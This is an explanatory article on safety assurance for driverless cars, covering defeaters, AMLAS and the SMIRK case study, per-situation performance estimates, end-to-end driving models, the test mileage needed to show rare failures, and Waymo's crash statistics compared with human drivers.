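Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false. For example, a log of a car steering between cones to avoid debris rebuts the planning goal. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. If every recorded closure in the recognition tests came from two contractors in one county, the car might still recognise closures elsewhere, but the tests would not show it.

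Version 3 of the GSN standard includes notation for such challenges, and a defeater can target any element of the diagram, including the context and assumptions, according to the research institute fortiss. The assumption that crews mark every closure with signs and cones is an obvious target. A closure has no cones until a worker puts out the first one, and police may close a lane with flares after a crash. More tests with cones would not cover these cases. The developer could gather evidence about flares and stationary work trucks, or narrow the context to closures with cones. Narrowing the context makes the claim easier to defend but leaves workers at closures without cones just as exposed, so the developer would need a separate claim about them.

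A strategy can also fail when every goal beneath it is true. Suppose a car joins the freeway from a ramp halfway along a closure. The first cone was never 250 metres ahead of it, so the car can enter the closed lane while the recognition goal remains true and the planner has nothing to respond to. The missing side claim is that timely recognition and correct planning cover every way into a closed lane. An engineer who has to write that claim down is much more likely to think of the ramp.

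The driving logs may have the worst flaw of all the evidence, although they look the strongest. If reviewers find closures by searching the logs for cones that the car detected, they will miss any closure that the car overlooked and count it neither as a closure passed nor as an entry. The logs could then show 30,000 closures without a single entry, even if the fleet had driven through several. To deal with this defeater, the developer needs a list of closures from another source, such as the road authority's work permits, to match against the cars' positions.

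Some doubts will remain, such as how the car behaves in the minute before the crew puts out any cones. *Assurance 2.0*, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the people writing a safety case to list its unresolved defeaters and explicitly accept them as residual doubts before they complete the case.

### How sure the authors are

One way to express confidence is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the "Baconian probability", written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x the number resolved. A team that found six problems with the closed-lane claim and resolved five would score 5|6. A less thorough team that found two and resolved both would score 2|2 and appear to have finished. The count also gives a flaw in the logs the same weight as an ambiguous word.

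Another way is to assign each claim a probability and combine them, but simple multiplication gives strange results. A reviewer who is 95% sure of the recognition goal, the planning goal and the side claim that joins them gets 0.95³, or 86%. A good operating record ought to make the top claim more believable, yet including it as a fourth factor of 95% lowers the result to 81%. Multiplication also treats doubts as independent, although one error in labelling closures could affect both the recognition tests and the logs. More elaborate formulas can avoid some of these problems, but they still rely on people's estimates of their own confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and in many situations they recommend resolving defeaters until none seems significant.

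A number is still useful because it can reveal doubts that the phrase "adequate confidence" would hide. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure that the car enters no more than one closure in 30,000, and that in the remaining 5% of cases they have misjudged it and it enters one in 100. The expected rate is then about one in 1,900, which is 16 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives, including logical soundness and probability, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats its view that no single measurement can replace them. A sensible compromise is to use probabilities to find the doubts that matter most, without treating the combined figure as a result in itself.

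### Confirming what people already believe

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave also warned that a diagram with "the system is acceptably safe" at the top can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone working on it already knows the answer they are supposed to reach.

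Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, makes a broader criticism, which Favarò and colleagues report in the 2023 paper. She argues that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and that people may write them after the design work to highlight its good points. She also objects that tree-shaped diagrams treat claims as independent. The closed-lane diagram has this fault because it separates recognition from planning. A planner may have to weigh an uncertain detection of cones against a certain detection of debris, and neither goal covers that decision.

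One response is to have someone else check the case. At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop the evaluation methods write the case, the owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them are internal to the company. An outside assessor would be more independent but might still not examine the case closely enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to scrutinise the work properly.

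Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Their framework therefore requires a search for defeaters, and an assessor may write a whole counter-case arguing that the claim is false. This changes the task from defending the car to finding out how it could fail, which partly answers Leveson's criticism. But a team that never thought of the ramp will not list it. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates, and Wagner and Carlan publicly invite readers to send in defeaters for theirs. A company that keeps its safety case private gets less of this help.

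*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), published by the engineering society SAE, describes a more systematic kind of review. Its three stages include tracing a developer's argument to cases already reviewed by others, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then evaluating the quality of the evidence in a structured way. Wagner applied the method to several developers' cases during development, when gaps are cheaper to fix. Comparison with a reviewed case should reveal that a developer left out maintenance or has no indicators. It is less likely to reveal a problem that is specific to one company's cars or that the reviewed case shares.

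None of these replies includes a measured effect on accidents, and there still appears to be no empirical evidence favouring safety cases over the alternatives, as Sujan and colleagues found. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the framework's manifesto, states that safety cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well but work poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. This observation comes from experienced practitioners who were proposing a replacement. An outcome study would be hard to do because serious accidents are rare and because regulators have usually introduced safety cases across a whole industry along with other reforms, which leaves no comparison group.

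The existing evidence consists mainly of individual cases. Wilkinson's oil platform operator found unprotected pipes while preparing a safety case, but the Nimrod team overlooked a fatal fire risk while preparing theirs. Favarò and colleagues (2023) also note that the quality of a safety argument does not show how good the driving system is. Researchers could more easily measure whether reviewers notice mistakes. They could plant known flaws in a safety case, such as the ramp or the biased logs, and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without a structured search for defeaters.

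## Assuring the trained model: requirements, data and tests

One goal in the closed-lane safety case was for the car to recognise a closure at least 250 metres before the first cone. That depends on a trained model, so the developer has to argue that the model's requirements and data were suitable and its tests fair. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for making this argument, called *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form.

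### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside development, and each stage produces part of the safety case. The method provides these parts as GSN diagram templates, which the developer fills in for the specific model. When tests in a late stage reveal a problem, the team returns to an earlier stage.

| Stage | Input | Output | What an assessor asks | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The system's safety requirements, design and operating domain | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses | Do these follow from the hazards of the whole system? | A team reuses the model in a system with different hazards |
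| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Would a model that meets these numbers be safe enough? | The team borrows a number, or picks one the model can reach |
| 3. Data | The measurable targets | Data requirements, and separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Do the data cover the domain, including its difficult parts? | Rare conditions are missing |
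| 4. Training | Development and internal test data | A chosen model and a log of decisions | Why this model and this threshold? | The team tunes the model to its own test data |
| 5. Verification | The chosen model and data its developers have not used | Independent test results | Were the tests independent and hard enough? | A good average hides a dangerous group |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model, its hardware and the rest of the system | Results for the whole system, and assumptions to monitor | Does the model still meet its requirements in place? | Compressing the model for the car's computer changes its outputs |

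Assessors should probably spend most time on the second stage, where a safety requirement becomes a number. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a stop-sign detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The team then replaces all three requirements with one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard benchmark score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, so a model might reach 0.90 with very few false signs while missing more than 5% of real ones. The team therefore has to show that a model that reaches the target also meets the three original requirements.

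Verification data should over-represent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The miss rate on these images is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary driving unless the developer weights the results by how often each condition occurs. Developers can also formally prove that small changes to an image leave the output unchanged, though these proofs do not yet scale to many industrial networks.

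AMLAS applies to any sector and takes the system's hazard analysis as given. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, is specific to road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full standard. It builds on two standards that carmakers already use. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover hardware faults and systematic errors in AI components, and extends the approach of ISO 21448 to wrong outputs from a model that is working as built. It also calls for developers to manage each dataset through its own life cycle, analyse the causes and effects of the model's errors, and justify their confidence in their training software tools. But it sets no pass mark for a pedestrian detector, so the developer still has to derive one.

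### SMIRK, a complete public example

Public safety cases often leave out the evidence, so outsiders can rarely check them. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took a pedestrian emergency-braking system through all six stages and released the code, the data and the full safety case, so outsiders can check the argument against the numbers. The detector is a small, now dated YOLOv5 network, and the system runs only in a simulator.

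SMIRK assists a human driver on rural roads. Its operating domain is deliberately narrow, covering only clear daytime weather, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, the network determines from the camera image whether it is a person. If it is, the car brakes at full power. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. The limit on false detections is stricter because the driver can still brake if the network misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking. The network may miss a pedestrian in 7% of images within 50 metres, but may produce only one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. These limits depend on having a driver, so using the network in a driverless car would mean starting again from the first stage.

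The network also has to make a correct detection in 93% of images within 80 metres. The team took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was adequate. They did not derive it from an acceptable rate of deaths, so it only weakly connects the model's performance to the whole car's risk.

The team scripted eight human figures, each walking or running through the same 616 scenarios. They assigned each figure to only one dataset, so no figure in the tests had appeared in training. The development data used three adults in casual or office clothes, and the verification data used a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Cones, pyramids and other simple shapes represented objects that should not trigger braking. Because the simulation contained only what the team put there, the counter-examples in the training data included hardly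 any of the bins, signs and animals found on real roads.

During training, the developers set the network's confidence threshold to meet the false-detection limit on development images. On the internal test images, which included cones and spheres, the network made four times as many false detections as the limit allowed. SMIRK therefore depends on a second network, an anomaly detector that rejects detections that look unlike the training data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then verified the system on 208,884 new images.

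| Measure on the verification data | Limit in the results | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

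Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement. That conclusion is doubtful for the last row, because the written requirement allows only 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, while the results use a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit, and an assessor who read only the results would not notice the discrepancy.

There is a larger problem in the second row. Without the anomaly detector, the system exceeded the limit on false detections, but the detector also rejected real people. It raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The published breakdown by group implies that, of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman, all within 50 metres. The three pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so the worker should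 appear in about a third of the close images. That puts the miss rate for the worker above 8%, over the 7% limit. The worker's clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data, and anomaly detectors are designed to flag such differences.

In the deployment stage, the team tested the whole system. They selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, crossing angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. The car started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, the car never braked unnecessarily.

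Four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, and the car stopped in time in all four. This is only mildly reassuring, because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, however clear the later images are. One wrong rejection could cancel the braking for that person, so a miss rate per image can understate the danger per encounter.

Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also report that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what because the partner companies were worried about liability. An assessor would normally want to see that record.

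Other teams have since used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, according to Paterson and colleagues. They also report that clinical use of a prostate-cancer tool revealed a hazard its designers had missed, which was that the tool could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists safety cases for the part of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts how other road users will move, and for learned components in a small research vehicle. The York team leaves larger real-world deployments to future work.

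### Performance in each situation

An average miss rate depends on the mix of test images. If SMIRK's verification data had contained fewer construction workers, the result would have improved without any change to the system. An average can also hide how little evidence there is for some parts of the operating domain. The 2026 method *CUBICS*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, addresses both problems.

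A developer first lists the conditions that affect the model, such as weather and lighting, and treats each combination as a separate situation. Within a situation, the method assumes that the model fails at a roughly constant rate. If the model has succeeded r times and failed s times there, the method calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = belief + prior × uncertainty

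The prior is the success rate the developer would assume without any data, here 0.5. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate equals the prior. As observations accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate depends more on the data.

The researchers trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and counted the people it found in the validation images.

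| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

For fog the calculation is 5/24 + 0.5 × 2/24 = 0.25. Under the same model of the data, the true rate is between about 10% and 44% with 95% probability. So 22 people are enough to show that the detector does much worse in fog than its average of 65%, but too few to tell whether it finds one person in ten or four in ten. The range may be too narrow, because people in the same image are not independent tests.

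In the most extreme case, the validation images contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain percentage would give a detection rate of 0%, whereas *CUBICS* gives an expected rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. That is useless as an estimate, but it shows the developer where to collect data. The method can also combine the results from all situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. The average stays at 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled figure, which treats all 24,650 observations as if they came from the same situation.

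With these results, a developer could decide to exclude fog at dawn and dusk from the operating domain, or collect more images there before deciding. An average would not support such decisions. Clear-weather results mislabelled as fog make performance in fog look better than it is, and a few such errors matter a great deal where data are scarce. When the conditions are uncertain, the method can split an observation between situations, for example 0.8 to one and 0.2 to another. It counts every miss equally, though missing a person 10 metres away matters far more than missing one 100 metres away. It also never discounts old evidence, so the estimates can become outdated when the model changes.

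Like narrow test slices, the situations soon have too little data as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no data. The choice of conditions also matters. Weather and lighting would not have separated SMIRK's construction worker from the other pedestrians, because the relevant condition was clothing.

### Models that drive end to end

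A developer can measure a detector's accuracy because its output, such as a box around a pedestrian, can be compared with the truth. An *end-to-end* driving model is a single network that turns camera images into steering and speed. None of its internal signals has to correspond to a pedestrian or a cone, so a 7% limit on missed pedestrians has no output to apply to. The data stage changes too, since the training label is often what a human driver did in a scene rather than a list of what the scene contained. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and the York researchers say it needs further work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

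Developers can still test what the car does, for example whether it stops for a pedestrian or stays out of a closed lane, but this produces less evidence per mile than testing a detector. A car that meets 100 pedestrians an hour gives its detector 100 chances to fail, while only a few of those encounters require the car to react. Failures are also harder to diagnose. If the car enters a closed lane, the developer cannot easily tell whether it overlooked the cones or misjudged the gap, or which other situations the same weakness affects.

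*Vision-language-action* models, a newer kind of end-to-end system, also accept instructions in ordinary language and produce a written commentary on their driving. A passenger may therefore tell the car to reverse when a child is standing behind it, a hazard that older safety cases did not cover. Yu and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for SimLingo, a camera-only research model of this type that drives in the CARLA simulator.

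They began with a hazard analysis of nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and extended it to record what should happen when an instruction is safe. From this they produced two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern.

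The patterns are a useful start, but the case has no test results to support its claims. Its goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly is the hardest to test separately in an end-to-end model. The instruction goals also depend on it. If the car has not detected the child, it will not identify the order to reverse as dangerous, so a test of refusals is partly a test of perception. The argument for accepting safe instructions also refers to avoiding penalty points in the simulator's scoring, which are a poor measure of harm to people.

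In October 2026 Japan proposed to the UN working group on automated driving a way to address end-to-end systems. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows international vehicle rules, Japan sees benefits in these systems, such as more flexible responses to traffic and cheaper deployment, because they depend less on detailed maps. It is concerned that people can see little of how the model makes decisions, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan suggested identifying the main issues, discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amending the rules accordingly. The group's second phase is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft rules due by January 2029.

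### Whether to require readable intermediate outputs

One possible requirement is that an end-to-end model also produce human-readable intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects or a map of the lanes it classifies as open. Developers could then estimate performance situation by situation, as with an ordinary detector. A runtime monitor could compare the list with radar data. After a crash with a pedestrian, investigators could check whether the pedestrian was on the list, which would partly address Japan's concern about finding causes.

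The main objection is that the readable output may have little to do with how the car steers. A network can produce an accurate list of pedestrians from one set of internal signals and choose its path from another, in which case good results for the list would be evidence only about the list. Written explanations have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues say that explanations increase passengers' sense of safety, but an explanation that does not match what the car is responding to would do so without making anyone safer.

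A stricter rule could allow the planner to receive only the readable list. This would guarantee the connection between the list and the plan, but it would discard anything the list has no entry for, such as a slight movement between parked cars. It would also separate recognition from planning, as the closed-lane diagram did, and a model that learns both together may make better decisions when a detection is uncertain.

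A rule about internal outputs would also favour particular designs, but the working group's mandate requires its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an alternative in October 2026. Carmakers would run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring, and regulators would not need AI-specific product tests or a new approval for each model update. This would suit any architecture, but well-run processes do not show how a particular model behaves. Waiving approval for updates also looks risky because retraining can introduce errors in cases the old model handled correctly.

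The disagreement depends largely on whether the intermediate output influences the car's actions. Developers can test this in a simulator by deleting a pedestrian from the model's internal list and seeing whether the car still brakes. If it does, the braking does not depend on the list, and the developer should not use the list's accuracy as evidence of safe driving. If the car no longer brakes, the list does affect braking, at least in the situations tested.

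The most reasonable rule would require this test of any developer who relies on intermediate outputs in a safety case, and would require every developer to be able to replay a crash and investigate its cause. Developers could still build models without readable outputs, but they would have to make up for the missing evidence with many more observations of the whole car, including in rare situations where it must react correctly to avoid killing someone.

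## How much operation it takes to show that a failure is rare

A developer who relies on observing the whole car needs to know how many miles are enough. The usual calculation treats crashes as a *Poisson process*, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate per mile. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 makes the same assumption in its emergency-braking example.

### Three divided by the target rate

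If a car has λ fatal failures per mile, the expected number in n miles is λn, and the probability of having none is

P(no failures in n miles) = e^(−λn)

A clean record rules out the rate λ with 95% confidence if a car that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 3.0 / λ

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its target. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

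If one person dies during the test, the developer must keep testing until the probability of at most one death, e^(−λn)(1 + λn), falls to 5%. That happens when λn reaches 4.74, after 435 million miles, which would take the same fleet almost 20 years. A second death raises the requirement to 578 million miles.

Cars safer than the average driver would often fail the original test of 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would average 1.4 to 1.5 deaths over that distance and would pass only 22% of the time. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that the car is less safe than the average driver.

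Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two harder questions.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
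| The car is better than people, if it is truly 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The same rule applies to any event that a developer can count. To show that emergency braking triggers without cause at most once in 6 million km, a carmaker needs 18 million km without a false stop. To show that a car enters at most one closed lane in 30,000, a developer needs 90,000 closures without an entry. If each car passes one closure every ten hours of driving, 100 cars driving around the clock would need about a year.

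Standards writers have not settled what to do when the required test mileage is impractically high. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the ISO 21448 calculation would require an infeasible amount of testing for such cars. They reviewed the known ways of reducing test mileage and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

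No practical test is long enough for the strictest targets. IEC 61508's highest safety integrity level extends down to 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They found that models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate do not remove the need for excessive testing. Running several separately written versions of a program does not remove it either, because the calculation then depends on the versions failing independently.

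*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high dependability in the same year. It also describes an awkward position in IEC 61508, where one part highly recommends probabilistic testing at the top level and another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

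Driverless cars are an easier case. At 30 mph, human driving causes about 3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, some 300 times the rate the strictest target allows. A large fleet accumulates hours quickly, but those hours are hard to get before release.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock assume that the developer knows nothing about the car except its mileage. Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends their conclusion only under that assumption. In practice a developer also has design analyses, track tests and simulations. Popov and colleagues argue that mass deployment needs some basis for confidence like this before the extensive driving begins.

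*Bayesian inference* combines earlier belief, called the prior, with new data. The full version needs a probability for every possible death rate, but nobody can justify all those probabilities. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one belief from the developer, such as "we are 90% sure that this car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". It then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

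For a record with no deaths, that prior puts the whole 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate, the worst value the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After 76 million miles without a death:

- a good car had a 92% chance of such a record, and 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828
- a bad car had a 44% chance, and 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044
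- the probability that the car is at least as safe as people is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044) = 95%

The earlier evidence cuts the driving needed for 95% confidence from 275 million miles to 76 million, or from 12.5 years to 3.5 for the 100 cars. The saving depends heavily on the prior.

| Belief before driving | Good car means a tenth of the human rate | Good car means half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
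| 95% sure that the car is good | 0 | 0 |
| 90% sure | 76 million | 137 million |
| 80% sure | 159 million | 286 million |
| 50% sure | 300 million | 540 million |

Someone who starts at 95% needs no driving at all, so the road test adds nothing to the case. Someone who starts at 50% may need more miles than Kalra and Paddock's rule requires, because the method assumes the worst about everything the person left unsaid. (The two kinds of 95% also differ. Theirs describes how often a bad car would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is a probability that this car is good.)

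A death leaves the developer with no support, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% at a death rate of zero, which the death has disproved. The developer can avoid this by also stating a floor, such as "no car has a rate below one death in 10 billion miles". With that floor and the 90% belief, one death raises the requirement from 76 million miles to about 504 million, more than the 435 million needed without any prior. Most of the benefit of the earlier evidence is therefore available only to a fleet with no deaths.

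The prior largely determines the answer, and a developer has an interest in setting it high. An assessor should ask for the result under several priors and check that the 90% is not based on miles that the developer also counts as new data.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

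The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that the company publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson and treat the human rate as known. This assumption has little effect because people drive billions of miles in these places.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
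| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The injury result is strong. The serious-injury result is also very unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on three crashes, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about sevenfold to nearly a hundredfold.

Figures for single cities need more care because the expected number of crashes can be small. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. By the Poisson formula, average drivers would have none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had ten, so Waymo's zero there is convincing evidence of a reduction.

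Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in them and that its serious-injury category includes deaths, so any fatal crash that met its counting rules is among the three in that category. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, we would expect roughly three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

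With one death, Waymo's fleet would need to drive 435 million miles. It had passed 220 million by March, according to Quartz (2026), and was adding roughly 50 million a quarter, so it would reach that total around spring 2027. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical 100 cars would have taken two decades to cover that distance. But their argument about proving safety *before* release still stands, because Waymo collects its evidence by carrying passengers among other road users, who bear the risk while the miles accumulate.

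### What counts as a human driver

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

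Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. The size of this correction is uncertain and may vary by city. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the reduction. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers. However, it leaves a crash out of the serious-injury category if it cannot get the police report in time, which favours Waymo. Two more crashes in that category would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

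A comparison can also go wrong by mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles. American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Deaths per mile, the measure that Kalra and Paddock used, has the same problem and is somewhat too strict a benchmark for a fleet.

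The average driver is the more contentious benchmark, because the average includes bad drivers and old cars. Excluding old cars made little difference in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25 million miles. The robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Excluding bad drivers is harder, because there are no separate statistics for careful ones.

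Waymo addresses this by simulating a careful driver in individual conflicts. Its older model mainly predicts when an attentive person would react. Researchers from Delft University of Technology and Waymo published a fuller model in *Nature Communications* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*). Waymo calls this model the Reference Driver and uses it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark".

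The simulated driver judges another vehicle by the size and growth of its image on the retina, so it cannot notice small speed differences far away. It predicts many paths the vehicle might take and gives more weight to the lawful ones. When events depart from its predictions, a measure of surprise builds up, and at a threshold the driver drops its plan and looks for a better one, such as braking or swerving. In one run, when the car ahead braked suddenly, the driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move its foot, a total of 1.4 seconds.

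In the 2025 preprint, Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to human data from two kinds of conflict, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's lane. The model reproduced many patterns in human driving, including failures. Most people in a driving simulator crashed when an oncoming car drifted straight at them, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

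That one setting can change the result of a benchmark, since a robotaxi that crashed in 65% of such runs would beat the first version of the model and lose to the second. The human groups were also small, with about 22 people for each type of drifting car. The researchers fitted the model to the ordinary volunteers in those studies, so calling it "careful and competent" is a further judgement that the fit alone does not support. The Reference Driver is still useful for examining single conflicts, where crash statistics help little, but it does not strengthen the 82% or the 95% figure.

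### Independent checks

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met that standard. Of those, 64 involved Waymos in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

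The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crashes and different years, and Waymo's extra weighting towards dense neighbourhoods may explain some of the gap.

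The IIHS study's judgements are independent, but its raw data are crash reports that the companies file and mileage that Waymo volunteers. No other company provides its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any competitor.

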